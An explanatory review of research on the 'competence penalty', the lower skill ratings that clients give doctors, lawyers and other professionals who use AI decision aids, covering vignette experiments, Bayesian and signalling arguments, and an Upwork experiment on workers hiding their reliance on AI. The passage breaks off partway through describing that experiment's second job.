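# Public stigma against professionals who use AI decision aids, and whether it reflects real differences in ability

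## What decision aids are, and what it would mean for distrust to be accurate

Doctors, lawyers, auditors and other professionals increasingly work with software that recommends a diagnosis or a course of action. Clients who learn of this often think less of the professional's skill. Economists and psychologists have studied this reaction in different ways and disagree about whether it is a mistake.

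In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2025) showed each of 1,276 American adults one version of an invented advertisement for a family doctor. The versions differed only in a line about artificial intelligence (AI), which some of them left out. People whose advertisement said the doctor used AI to help with diagnosis rated the doctor as slightly less competent than people whose advertisement did not mention AI, and they were less willing to book an appointment.

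Not everyone reads the line that way. Many focus group participants in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* took AI use as a sign that a physician was keeping up with new technology. One patient quoted in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* said, "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another wanted to be told so that he would know software had influenced the doctor's opinion. So the newcomer could conclude that the first doctor needs help, that she is conscientious, or nothing at all, and he has no easy way to check whether he is right.

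He has no easy way to check because medical care is a credence good, a service whose buyer cannot judge even afterwards whether it was the right one. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) traces the idea to Darby and Karni's 1973 work and puts lawyers, car mechanics and financial advisers in the same class as doctors. In its stock example, a mechanic replaces a car's whole leaking cooler when a new gasket would have been enough, and the car runs, so the owner never finds out. The paper also describes a field experiment in which one patient who needed no dental treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists, and 50 of them recommended some. Most of this literature is about dishonesty, but buyers have much the same trouble judging skill. *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* (Liu, Rasch and colleagues, 2025) notes that economic theory has generally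 assumed that experts diagnose perfectly, whereas real radiologists, for instance, differ in how well they diagnose pneumonia.

### The terms

A decision aid is software that recommends a diagnosis or decision to a professional who has the final say. Decision aids range from statistical formulas that turn a few symptoms into a risk score to current AI models that read the whole case. A program that only books appointments is not a decision aid, and neither is one that sends its diagnosis straight to the patient. *Conspicuous by Its Absence* (Dai and Singh, 2020) uses a broader category that groups AI tools with blood tests and X-rays, because each can replace the doctor's own judgement. That suits the paper's purpose, but its model assumes a test that is never wrong, and no decision aid is that accurate.

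The competence penalty is the lower rating of skill that clients or colleagues give a professional because they know he or she uses a decision aid. The term describes the raters' judgments, whether or not those judgments are accurate. *Influence of physician and consumer demographics on AI-use penalties in primary care* (Reis, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses the broader phrase "AI-use penalty", which also covers how warm a doctor seems and whether people would book with her.

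That rating should be kept separate from the professional's personal ability, which is how accurate he or she is without the aid, and from aided performance, which is how accurate the same person is with it. Personal ability and aided performance can also differ widely. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) describes an experimental market in which less able experts diagnose correctly 50% of the time and more able experts 75%. Either kind reaches 90% by renting a decision aid and using it correctly. A less able expert who uses the aid correctly is therefore more accurate than a more able one without it, although the aid does not change the personal ability of either.

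### An old worry

Doctors worried that tools would lower their standing long before computers. For centuries, university-trained physicians in Europe considered instruments beneath them and left them to lower-status healers. Computers later raised a similar concern. According to Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (1981), Schwartz argued in 1970 that physicians were wary of formal decision aids because they saw them as a threat to their jobs and professional stature. Laboratory tests also drew suspicion, and in 1974 Schroeder and colleagues, whom Dai and Singh quote, described heavy users of tests as "less competent physicians who attempt to compensate for clinical deficiencies". It is less clear how many doctors shared the fear about computers. When Teach and Shortliffe surveyed 146 physicians around 1980, the average respondent thought it somewhat unlikely that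 computer consultation would diminish the patient's image of the physician. But 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the sample was not random, and all of them were guessing what patients would think of tools that few doctors had. As late as 1987, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, an essay in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, reported that few if any such programs had an active role as consultants to physicians.

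### Is the distrust justified?

That sounds like one question, but it contains at least three.

One question is whether professionals who normally use a decision aid have less ability, meaning they would get fewer cases right than non-users if everyone worked through the same cases unaided. They might, because of selection, a difference between the groups that existed before anyone used the tool. For example, professionals who struggle may be more likely to seek help. Users might also have lost some skill by relying on the software. In either case the lower rating of their skill would be correct today, although the remedy would differ.

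Another is about service. Does a patient who goes to a user get a worse diagnosis than a patient who goes to a non-user? Here the right comparison is between the aided performance of the users and the personal ability of the non-users, since that is what each patient would actually receive. (A hospital deciding whether to buy the software has a different comparison to make, between the same doctors with and without it.)

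The last question is whether the penalty is the right size. Even if professionals who use decision aids are less able, clients can mark them down too much or too little. This is hard to settle because people rate professionals on a five- or seven-point scale, while ability is measured in error rates, and there is no agreed way to convert one into the other.

The answers can differ. Suppose that in Erlei and Meub's market only the less able experts rent the aid. A client who thinks the renters have less personal skill is then right, by 25 percentage points, but he would still get a more accurate diagnosis from them, 90% against 75%. Renting costs 10 coins, which the experts pass on in their prices. On the paper's figures, the client can expect about 57 coins from a visit to either kind of expert, so long as the renters use the aid properly. His correct belief about their skill therefore gives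 him no reason to avoid them. If he concluded that their advice was worthless, he would be right that they are less skilled but would greatly overstate the difference.

The opposite combination is equally possible in principle. Users and non-users might be equally able, but users might too often accept bad recommendations and so make errors they would have avoided working alone. People would then be mistaken to rate users as less skilled, though avoiding them would be sensible.

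The figures of 50, 75 and 90% are design choices and don't measure the ability of actual doctors. Erlei and Meub concede that it may be too strong to assume that weaker experts catch up completely, though they think it almost certain that weaker experts gain more from such systems. Their clients also know that an expert can pay for the aid and then ignore it, so 90% is an upper limit.

People may also object to a decision aid for reasons that have little to do with skill. Reis and colleagues mention worries about data protection, rising costs and less contact with the doctor. These worries are not claims about the doctor's ability, so evidence about ability would neither confirm nor refute them.

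### What use implies about ability

Suppose the newcomer does care about skill. How much should he lower his estimate of the doctor who uses the aid? Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, gives the answer. For simplicity, let there be two kinds of expert, able and less able:

P(able | use) = (s × a) / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

The left-hand side is the probability that an expert who uses a decision aid is able. On the right, s is the share of able experts in the profession, a is the proportion of able experts who use the aid, and b is the proportion of less able experts who use it. The numerator, s × a, is the fraction of the profession that is able and uses the aid. The denominator adds the fraction that is less able and uses the aid, so the formula gives able users as a share of all users.

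Whether use of the aid should raise or lower the estimate depends on how a compares with b. If the two kinds of expert use the aid equally often, the formula returns s, and the newcomer has learned nothing about the doctor. If the less able use it more often, a user is less likely to be able than a doctor picked at random, and some distrust is warranted. If the able use it more often, the focus-group patients who thought better of such a doctor were right. When s is close to 1, most users are able even if the less able are much more likely to use the aid, so judging any one user to be less able would usually be wrong. For a doctor who does not use the aid, the same formula holds with 1 − a and 1 − b in place of a and b.

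In principle, this also gives a benchmark for how much distrust is proportionate. A client who knew s, a and b and followed the rule would lower his estimate by a definite amount, and any further reduction would be excessive. In practice he guesses all three. He also sees only what doctors choose to tell him, so in the case of the advertisements the relevant a and b are the proportions of each kind of doctor who use the aid and say so, which may be very different from the proportions who use it.

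A client may have evidence of an expert's ability besides the expert's use of a decision aid. Erlei and Meub apply the same rule to repeated visits to one expert, where a run of unsolved problems gradually gives the client reason to suspect low ability. Where clients can learn in this way, a first impression based on the software should matter less and less.

### Signals, pooling and separating

So far a and b have been fixed habits, but professionals know others are watching, and some may choose their tools with that in mind. Economists call a visible choice a signal when others can infer a hidden quality from it because the choice is easier for some people than for others. For example, a ten-year guarantee is cheap for a firm whose machines last and ruinous for one whose machines break, so buyers can reasonably take it as evidence of quality. A line in an advertisement that any doctor could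 add for free is not a signal in this strict sense, though patients may still treat it as a clue.

Working without a decision aid could signal ability, because an able doctor makes a few extra mistakes without one and a weaker doctor makes many. Dai and Singh build a model on this difference, in which a doctor cares about both her patients and her reputation among colleagues.

Such situations can settle into different equilibria, which are stable outcomes in which nobody gains by changing course alone. In a separating equilibrium, the able and the less able act differently and so reveal themselves. In the one Dai and Singh find, able doctors skip the test and less able doctors order it, and colleagues correctly infer each doctor's ability. In terms of Bayes' rule, a is zero and b is one, so anyone who orders the test is certainly less able, and distrust of that doctor's personal ability is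 accurate. But the test in the model always reveals the patient's true condition, so the less able doctor's patients always get the right diagnosis, at the price of the test, while the able doctor is sometimes wrong.

In a pooling equilibrium, stronger and weaker experts act alike, so an observer learns nothing about their ability from what they do. In Erlei and Meub's theory, the market starts in such an equilibrium before the aid arrives. Every expert charges the same prices and always sells the larger treatment, so differences in diagnostic skill don't show. Liu and colleagues find that when weaker experts copy the prices of stronger ones, the weaker experts earn more than they would if customers could tell them apart, and the stronger ones earn less. Stronger experts therefore have a reason to look for some behaviour that weaker ones cannot profitably copy.

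### What a vignette experiment can establish

Much of the evidence on the competence penalty comes from vignette experiments, in which people rate a described professional and the researcher varies one detail at random. The advertisements of Reis and colleagues are an example. Because readers are randomly assigned to see a line about AI or not, the groups are alike on average, and if their ratings differ by more than chance would produce, that line caused the difference. This is a strong method for showing that a penalty exists.

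An advertisement that doesn't mention AI leaves readers to guess whether the doctor uses it, and some may assume that every doctor now does. Reis, Choi and colleagues therefore compared doctors who say they use AI with doctors who say they never do. This avoids the guessing, but the gap between the two groups now includes any credit that readers give for an explicit "never", which few real practices are likely to advertise. The researchers add that real patients usually know more about a doctor than an advertisement tells them, which may weaken the effect.

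None of this shows whether real users are less able. The doctor in the advertisement is fictional and has no error rate. More importantly, the researcher assigned the AI to her by chance, whereas real doctors decide for themselves, so the experiment excludes any tendency for more or less able doctors to choose AI. A penalty in a vignette also does not prove prejudice. Even if the two advertisements are otherwise identical, the reader still has to guess how good the doctor is, and a lower guess is reasonable if less able doctors really do adopt such tools more often.

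To find out whether professionals who choose to use a decision aid in their own practice differ in ability from those who do not, a researcher would have to test real professionals from both groups on the same cases, without the aid, and compare their scores.

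## How much clients mark down professionals who use decision aids

Most experiments on doctors find that participants rate those who use decision aids as less competent. The difference is usually modest, and its size depends on what the software does and which doctor serves as the comparison. There is less evidence on lawyers, financial advisers and therapists, and in every profession very little of the evidence comes from clients making real choices.

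### The early experiments

Arkes, Shaffer and Medow (2007), in *Patients Derogate Physicians Who Use a Computer-Assisted Diagnostic Aid*, ran four experiments in which people read about a visit to a doctor and then judged the doctor. In two of them, students imagined being a patient with a possible ankle fracture or a possible deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot, usually in the leg). Depending on the version they read, the doctor used no decision aid, an unspecified aid, or an aid from a prestigious medical centre. Students rated the visit on five criteria, of which the researchers considered diagnostic ability the most important. The unaided doctor always received the highest rating for diagnostic ability, including when the other doctor's aid came from a prestigious centre.

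Students are not typical patients, so the researchers repeated the comparison with 74 people in a clinic waiting room and got the same ranking. They then tested 131 third- and fourth-year medical students, using a doctor who either had no aid, followed its recommendation, or overruled it by treating the patient more or less aggressively than it advised. The medical students also rated the unaided doctor the best diagnostician. Doctors who overruled the aid had not handed the case over to it, yet they still ranked below the unaided doctor. Consulting the aid may have been enough to lower the rating, though some students may have thought it unwise to ignore good advice.

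### The size of the penalty

The advertisement experiment by Reis and colleagues is more informative about the size of the gap. One version of the advertisement did not mention AI, and the other three each said that the doctor used it for one purpose: diagnosis, administration or planning treatment. The researchers registered the study in advance, ran it in January 2025 and set quotas so that the sample would resemble the US adult population. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 5.

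The table shows the average ratings, with Cohen's d in brackets. Cohen's d is the difference from the silent advertisement's average divided by the typical spread of individual ratings. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Advertisement | Competence | Trustworthiness | Empathy | Willingness to book |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 3.85 | 3.88 | 4.00 | 3.61 |
| AI for administration | 3.71 (0.16) | 3.66 (0.26) | 3.80 (0.28) | 3.32 (0.28) |
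| AI for diagnosis | 3.66 (0.22) | 3.62 (0.30) | 3.82 (0.22) | 3.16 (0.40) |
| AI for treatment | 3.58 (0.30) | 3.61 (0.32) | 3.72 (0.34) | 3.15 (0.41) |

All of these drops are statistically significant, but they are small. Mentioning AI for diagnosis lowered the doctor's competence rating by 0.19 points, about 5% of the scale's range. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random reader of the advertisement that didn't mention AI would rate the doctor's competence higher than a random reader of the diagnosis version would about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For willingness to book, the figure is about 61%. Even the lowest competence rating, 3.58, is above the middle of the scale.

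Using AI only for paperwork lowered the doctor's competence rating by 0.14 points, compared with 0.19 for diagnostic AI, and the three AI versions did not differ significantly on any rating. Paperwork software seems to imply little about diagnostic skill, so a good part of the penalty may be a reaction to the word "AI" and have little to do with help in diagnosis. The margins of error are too wide to say how large a part.

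In the diagnosis version, empathy ratings fell by as much as competence ratings. Some readers may have reasoned that a doctor with AI would spend less time with them, but a general dislike that lowers every rating would produce the same result. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen found a different pattern among 249 participants. People trusted a diagnosis less when a doctor made it with AI than when a doctor made it alone, but relational and emotional ratings of the two consultations did not differ significantly. Their experiment had only a fifth as many participants, though, so it could easily have missed a drop in warmth as small as the one in the table.

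### Whether avoiding the aid earns credit

The table could understate the gap between doctors who use AI and doctors who openly avoid it, because an advertisement that doesn't mention AI doesn't tell readers that the doctor works without it. Chen and Cui (2025) measured that gap in June 2024, in *Impact of AI-Assisted Diagnosis on American Patients’ Trust*. In their study, 1,762 American adults read about "Doctor M", a doctor of average experience and expertise. One group read nothing about AI, another read that the doctor did not use it, and the other two read that the doctor used AI "such as ChatGPT" to a moderate or an extensive degree when evaluating symptoms and choosing treatments.

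On a scale from 0 to 1, the average intention to seek help from Doctor M was 0.63 if the profile said the doctor avoided AI, 0.50 if it didn't mention AI, 0.34 if it described moderate use and 0.30 if it described extensive use. Nearly half of the 0.29 gap between avoidance and moderate use comes from the higher intention when the profile explicitly ruled out AI instead of not mentioning it. The paper's main effect is a standardised coefficient of −0.45, where 0 means no relationship. It groups doctors whose profiles didn't mention AI with those who avoided it, so it overstates how much intention would fall if a doctor disclosed AI use instead of not mentioning it.

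Even against the silent profile, the drop for moderate use was 16% of the scale, compared with 11% for willingness to book in Reis and colleagues' diagnosis version. The mention of ChatGPT may explain some of this. Chen and Cui think patients may question the professionalism or judgement of a doctor who relies on a general-purpose chatbot, which is a complaint about the choice of tool. Participants also knew almost nothing else about Doctor M, except that the doctor had average expertise. Their trust in Doctor M "as a professional" still fell sharply, so either they did not fully believe the description or professional trust covers more than skill.

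In *Effect of Having, but Not Consulting, a Computerized Diagnostic Aid*, Pezzo, Nash and colleagues (2022) had participants read about a diagnosis by a physician or a car mechanic that turned out well or badly. Half also read that the expert had a decision aid available but never consulted it, while the other half read nothing about an aid. Not consulting the aid made no significant difference to the physician's competence ratings, whatever the outcome. The mechanic was rated more competent for not consulting it, but only when the outcome was bad. This is odd, since one might expect people to blame an expert who got a diagnosis wrong with help at hand.

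In a follow-up experiment, participants read only stories with a bad outcome and were told that the aid was more accurate than the physician. They thought better of a physician who didn't consult the aid because he believed he already knew what it would say than of one who didn't trust it. They thought no worse of either than of a physician in a story without an aid.

Participants gave doctors credit for avoiding decision aids in Chen and Cui's experiment, but gave physicians none in Pezzo and colleagues'. One possible reason is that readers made different assumptions when a story didn't mention software. If they assumed the doctor worked alone, learning that he ignored the computer would have told them little. By 2024 some readers may have suspected that any doctor was using ChatGPT, in which case a denial would have reassured them. The experiments also differed in timing, because Chen and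 Cui asked people to choose a doctor in advance, whereas Pezzo and colleagues asked for a judgment once the outcome was known.

### After a mistake

A decision aid can protect a doctor's reputation when things go wrong. In *Physician evaluation following medical errors* (2006), Pezzo and Pezzo had students judge a doctor whose aid was right more often than doctors in general. If the doctor followed the aid and missed the diagnosis, the students considered him less negligent than a doctor who had not used one. If he followed it and was right, they thought less of his decision than of an unaided doctor's. They seem to have given the aid some of the blame for the error and some of the credit for the success. They considered a doctor who defied the aid and made a mistake about as much at fault as one who had not used an aid. Medical students were less harsh than undergraduates, but they predicted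 the undergraduates' answers accurately, so future doctors may have a fair idea of how the public will judge them.

In the 2022 experiments, participants also gave high ratings to a physician who consulted the aid and followed its advice, and low ratings to one who consulted it and ignored the advice. This comparison is not quite fair. According to *How the UK public views the use of diagnostic decision aids* (Nurek and Kostopoulou, 2023), the aid was wrong in the story where the physician followed it and right in the story where he ignored it, so the physician who ignored it passed up the correct diagnosis.

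Nurek and Kostopoulou's own experiment with 730 British adults does not have this problem, because participants gave their first ratings before they knew what the patient had. A family doctor consulted a program approved by the National Health Service, and the program recommended a test to rule out a serious disease. Satisfaction was about 20 points higher on a 100-point scale if the doctor ordered the test than if he did not, or about 14 points higher if the test was invasive. There was no unaided doctor in the experiment, so it cannot show a competence penalty. But only 6% of participants said that doctors should never use such programs, and 60% said that they should use them most of the time or always. (About 80% of the sample had a university degree, far more than in the British population.)

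### How the doctor uses the aid

In the University of Würzburg's *Reservations about physicians who use artificial intelligence* (2025), Reis and colleagues speculated that people are "concerned that doctors blindly trust the AI". If so, the penalty should shrink when the doctor visibly uses her own judgment.

In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked participants in Germany to imagine four visits to an eye clinic. In one version, the doctor examined images of the retina without AI. In another, AI only highlighted features in the images. In a third, it also suggested a diagnosis. Among 489 participants, trust in the doctor's decisions averaged 5.28 out of 7 without AI, 5.37 with highlighting and 5.00 with a suggested diagnosis. Ratings of the doctor's trustworthiness, which included whether she seemed capable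 and competent, fell from 5.33 without AI to 4.93 with a suggested diagnosis, or about 7% of the scale. This is close to the drop in trustworthiness that Reis and colleagues found for diagnostic AI.

A second experiment with 570 people also varied when the doctor looked at the AI's output. Trust in her decisions was 5.17 without AI and 4.87 when she looked at the AI's suggested diagnosis alongside the images. When she made her own assessment first, trust was 5.35, not significantly different from the figure without AI. With AI highlighting, trust was at least 5.51, higher than without AI, whether she looked at the highlighting before or after making her own assessment.

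A fixed penalty for any use of AI would not easily explain these results. Part of the explanation may be that people who see an advertisement learn only that a doctor uses AI, while in the clinic stories she examined the images and made the final decision herself. Nurek and Kostopoulou also cite older work by Palmeira and Spassova in which people preferred an expert with a decision aid to an expert without one.

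However, the participants were mostly in their twenties, and the analysis excluded people who could not correctly say how the doctor had used the AI. In the second experiment, this excluded 189 of 850 respondents. Including them barely changed the pattern, but since more than a fifth of respondents missed some detail of how the doctor worked, a doctor who wants credit for thinking first has to make sure her patients notice.

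### Lawyers, financial advisers and counsellors

In the law, most of the recent evidence comes from opinion polls. *The State of Client Trust in AI-Enabled Legal Services*, Carvill's report for the polling company Censuswide, describes a survey that asked British consumers to choose between two similar law firms. If one of the firms used AI, that would put off 38% of them and attract 30%, while 31% did not mind. The balance is negative, but an average rating on a five-point scale would hide how divided people were.

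Clients also distinguish between tasks, but not as the medical studies might suggest. Legal Futures' *Clients uncomfortable about widespread use of AI* describes a survey of 642 clients, most of whom were comfortable with lawyers using AI for work such as legal research and less comfortable with AI in case management and administration. Research takes more legal skill than administration, so clients who objected to AI because it made lawyers look less skilled would probably have shown the opposite preference. In Carvill's figures, the most common worry was a lack of human oversight, which 49% mentioned. Neither survey measured a competence penalty, because respondents did not rate a particular lawyer's ability.

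The evidence on financial advice is even less direct. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026), in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*, wrote the same recommendations in the style of an AI assistant, a certified planner and an online forum, then varied the label on each text. The 285 American participants preferred the planner's style on nine of ten ratings, and most of these preferences held without a label. Adding correct labels changed the ratings little. Text in the AI style was rated higher for overall quality under an expert's label than with no label (Cohen's d = 0.47). These ratings are of the advice, so the experiment does not show whether clients would think less of a human adviser who uses software to prepare a plan.

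There is evidence from real clients in counselling, although it concerns a different fear. Shah, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Are you an AI?*, analysed 75,777 conversations on an Indian crisis helpline where trained people answer WhatsApp messages. The helpline forbids counsellors to use unsanctioned AI. Using a language model, the researchers found 1,157 conversations in which the client suspected that AI was involved. Clients explicitly wanted a human in 250 of these and preferred AI in two. They most often complained that AI lacks empathy, and fewer called it unhelpful.

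These clients feared they were talking to a machine, which is different from thinking less of a counsellor who consults software. When counsellors in the study assured clients that they were talking to a human, 55% of the clients became less suspicious and another 28% moved on. When counsellors steered the conversation back to the client's problem without answering, about half of the clients pressed the point, grew frustrated or left.

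### Ratings, payments and choices

A person who rates a fictional doctor 3.66 instead of 3.85 loses nothing by it, so we can't tell from the rating whether they would choose another doctor or pay less.

The best evidence on pay comes from outside the professions. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies with 4,956 participants, who consistently paid workers less for using AI. Some studies used hypothetical payments, but in others participants set real pay for gig workers. The penalty held across different tasks and regardless of how good participants thought the output was. The paper links it to perceived effort and to how much of the work the worker seems to do. Customers can pay less for either reason without doubting the worker's skill, so lower pay is not necessarily a judgment of competence. Customers can also usually tell whether a gig worker has done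 a simple task properly, but not whether a diagnosis is correct.

In medicine, AI use seems to affect willingness to book a doctor more than willingness to follow the doctor's advice. Reis and colleagues found that it reduced willingness to book more than it reduced ratings of competence. Schaffernak and colleagues found that willingness to follow the doctor's advice hardly changed. In their first experiment it was 5.55 out of 7 without AI and 5.42 with a suggested diagnosis, a difference that could easily be chance. The two results are compatible, because passing over an advertisement carries little risk, but the patient in their eye-clinic stories had just received worrying news and would have taken a risk by refusing treatment. Schaffernak and colleagues also point out that most answers were already near the top of the scale, so small differences could have gone unnoticed.

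Some other studies ask people to choose between alternatives, which is closer to what clients do. The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes one in which American adults were more likely to choose medical AI if a clinician was present and if the AI performed better. But the study used hypothetical scenarios and asked which kind of AI people would accept, so it didn't measure how using AI affects a doctor's standing.

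The ratings also may not carry over to real visits. Victoria Shaffer, one of the researchers behind the 2007 experiments, told American Medical News (2013) that people who see no white coat and no degrees on the wall may trust a doctor less than they would in person. She also expected the penalty for using decision aids to be larger outside universities, because students are at ease with computers. Chen and Cui's results give little support to that expectation, since the gap in their sample was much the same at every age and level of education. Patients in the focus groups for *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* said that their opinion of a doctor depended on their personal dealings with the doctor, whatever tools the doctor used. Schaffernak and colleagues set their stories in unfamiliar clinics to exclude the influence of such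 relationships.

Clients' real choices are hard to study partly because clients seldom know whether a professional uses AI. Legal Cheek's *Lawyers embracing AI but leaving clients in the dark* (2026) reports a survey by the legal software company Clio in which 89% of British and Irish legal professionals used AI, but only 7% of clients remembered their lawyer mentioning it. In the same survey, 81% of firms said they told clients at least occasionally. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) reports that many freelancers also kept quiet, because they thought a strongly opposed client was unlikely and the gains from AI were large. It found that 78% of clients would allow freelancers to use AI and 66% of freelancers thought they were allowed to, but more clients than freelancers believed the freelancer should disclose it. If professionals mostly keep quiet, the penalty found in experiments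 may have little effect on them in practice.

### Whether the penalty is changing

The figures above cannot show a trend because the experiments used different scales, descriptions and comparison doctors. The larger gap that Chen and Cui found in 2024 therefore does not mean that attitudes had softened by the time Reis and colleagues ran their study seven months later.

In Chen and Cui's sample, the gap was smallest among those who used AI most often. If using AI makes people more comfortable with doctors who use it, the penalty should shrink as AI spreads. But people who already liked AI may have used it more, in which case wider use would reduce the penalty less. The gap was slightly larger among participants who said they knew a lot about AI, although that result was not statistically significant.

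On the Indian helpline, the share of conversations in which clients suspected AI rose from 0.8% in June 2024 to 2.6% in March 2025. The possibility occurred to more clients, but they had not necessarily become more hostile to AI. Some may also have been reacting to the automated messages that open many of the conversations. As far as the helpline knows, the counsellors they suspected were not using AI.

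## The view that the distrust is a mistake

The simplest explanation of the competence penalty is that people are wrong to see professionals who use decision aids as less competent. On this view, the aids are usually at least as accurate as the experts who consult them, so a careful doctor should use one. People distrust software more than its record warrants and think less of anyone who relies on it, even when the software has nothing to do with diagnosis. If so, they are penalizing good practice, which may discourage professionals from using tools that would help their clients.

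### What the record of statistical rules supports

Researchers usually credit the claim that formulas match or beat experts to a 1989 article in *Science* by the psychologists Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Paul Meehl. Meehl had begun counting such comparisons in a 1954 book about predictions such as whether a prisoner would stay out of jail on parole. He found about 20 studies in which experts and a statistical rule used the same information, and the experts did better in none of them. Most of the rules added up a few facts about a person, each with a fixed weight, and Dawes and Corrigan showed in 1974 that even improvised or random weights could work well. In 1966 Sawyer reviewed studies in which the experts could also draw on sources such as interviews, and still found no evidence in their favour. In a 1996 preface to his book, which Pollock quotes in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus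 Statistical Prediction*, Meehl reported that the count had reached 136 studies from many fields, of which no more than 5% favoured the expert.

The 136 studies are strong evidence about formulas, but they compare a rule with an unaided expert. A doctor with a decision aid has the final say and can overrule good advice or accept bad advice. The studies therefore suggest how much a professional could gain from an aid, but only trials of aided care can show how much patients do gain. The studies also measure results rather than personal ability. A client could accept all of them and still believe that weaker doctors lean on software. He might even cite them, because the doctors who do worst without good software gain the most from it.

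### Distrust of software

Those who hold this view must also explain why people would misjudge such tools. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people often chose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical algorithm. Watching the algorithm at work made them more reluctant to use it, even if they saw it beat the human, because they lost confidence in it faster than in a person who made the same mistake. Dietvorst's follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cites a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. Those that did made fewer errors, though better-run firms may also be quicker to adopt algorithms.

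If people judge an algorithm's errors more harshly than a person's, they may well think less of a doctor who follows one, but there is little evidence that they do. The participants in these experiments were choosing a source of forecasts for themselves, not rating someone else's skill. They were also reacting to errors they had seen, whereas readers of a doctor's advertisement have never seen the software in use. Some readers may remember a chatbot's mistakes, but they would then be judging the doctor's software by a different tool.

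The aversion isn't universal either. Logg, Minson and Moore's *Algorithm appreciation* (2019) found that people often prefer algorithmic judgment to human judgment, and pointed out that people readily let software choose their films, routes and dates. Distrust of software therefore can't be a fixed trait that explains every penalty for using it.

The distrust is harder to justify when AI is used only for paperwork. In the advertisement experiment by Reis, Reis and Kunde, AI for administration lowered the doctor's competence rating almost as much as AI for diagnosis. By Bayes' rule, readers should lower their estimate only if less able doctors are more likely to advertise paperwork software, and it is hard to see why they would be. Readers may have inferred that the doctor also used AI for medical decisions. That would make the lower rating less unreasonable, but the advertisement did not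 mention such use.

### An experiment with real workers

The advertisement studies used invented doctors, but Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, used real workers whose accuracy was known. In July 2025 he hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace for remote work, and one of them later withdrew their data. Each earned $10 for sorting 50 blurred photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Workers chose a category, then saw the AI's choice and could switch to it if the two differed. Almog correctly told them that the AI was right 85% of the time. On their own, they were right about 55% of the time.

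They were also competing for a second job at double the pay. Almog told them he would invite 30% of them back and that a human resources specialist would score each worker to guide the choice. The specialist's instructions were to consider only how accurate each worker would be in another session of the same task, with the same AI help. Workers in the private group knew that the specialist would see only their final accuracy, while those in the public group knew that the specialist would also see how often they had changed an answer after seeing the AI's.

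Making reliance on the AI visible should have made no difference, since the specialist could see how accurate everyone was and had no reason to care how they achieved it. Yet workers adopted the AI's answer on 30.5% of images when their reliance was private and 26.2% when it was visible, and accuracy fell from 79.1% to 76.4%. (These figures combine the public group with a similar third group.) On images where the AI disagreed with the worker, adoption fell from 64% to 56%.

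Workers whose reliance was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and the workers did not get better at spotting bad advice. Their extra rejections of AI answers were about as useful as random ones. Almog simulated workers in the private group rejecting a random 14% of the AI answers they had accepted. This reduced their average gain from the AI from 23.8 percentage points to 20.4, almost exactly the gain of the workers whose reliance was visible (20.3).

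Almog explains this with a simple model. Let p be a worker's confidence that her first answer is right, and κ the probability that the AI is right. If only accuracy counts, she should switch whenever p is no higher than κ. If she thinks the evaluator also marks workers down for reliance, she should switch only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the penalty for one more percentage point of reliance, measured in points of accuracy. When p lies between κ − λ and κ, she keeps an answer that she thinks is more likely to be wrong than the AI's. That is sensible for someone who wants the second job, so the experiment doesn't show that the workers made a mistake. It shows what they thought the evaluator would do, and what that belief cost in accuracy.

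### Reassurance and public feedback

Almog also tested whether workers worried only because the specialist knew so little about them. He told the third group that he had assured the specialist that all candidates had a solid record on Upwork. Their reliance on AI was as visible as the public group's. He expected the reassurance to soften the effect, but adoption fell by 4.6 points in this group and by 4.0 in the public group, a difference well within chance. In questionnaires, workers often said the message raised the specialist's expectations, which they tried to meet by using less AI. The message was also fairly general. A good record on Upwork doesn't show that someone can identify a blurred oven, so workers may still have wanted to prove themselves at this task.

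Almog then looked at what workers feared that relying on the AI would imply about them. He told them that the company would leave public feedback on their profiles, and he let them choose whether its closing sentence would praise their effort, their skill or their confidence in their own judgment. In the private group, 57.3% chose effort, 30.8% skill and 11.9% confidence. Workers in the other two groups learned that the feedback would also include whether they had used the AI more or less than average. Among them, 25.8% chose confidence, more than double the private group's share, while 48.7% chose effort and the share choosing skill also fell.

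This result fits poorly with the view that the stigma is only about competence, because the workers seem to have worried more about looking unsure of themselves than about looking unskilled. But Almog had also reminded them that heavy reliance on AI might concern future employers, and that the sentence they chose could help address this. A sentence about confidence in their own judgment was the obvious choice after such a hint. No feedback mentioned AI in the end, because Almog had promised to drop the information for everyone if any worker objected, and about 30% did.

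### The workers as judges

The most direct evidence on whether the distrust is a mistake comes from the second job, which 135 workers accepted. Before labelling any more images, the 93 whose reliance on the AI had been visible took the specialist's role, and each scored 20 profiles of other returning workers from 0 to 100. The profiles showed only a worker's accuracy in the first job and how often the worker had changed an answer to match the AI's. Almog would then pair the evaluator with one of the 20, with better odds for those the evaluator ranked higher, and pay 25 cents for every image that this partner labelled correctly in the second job.

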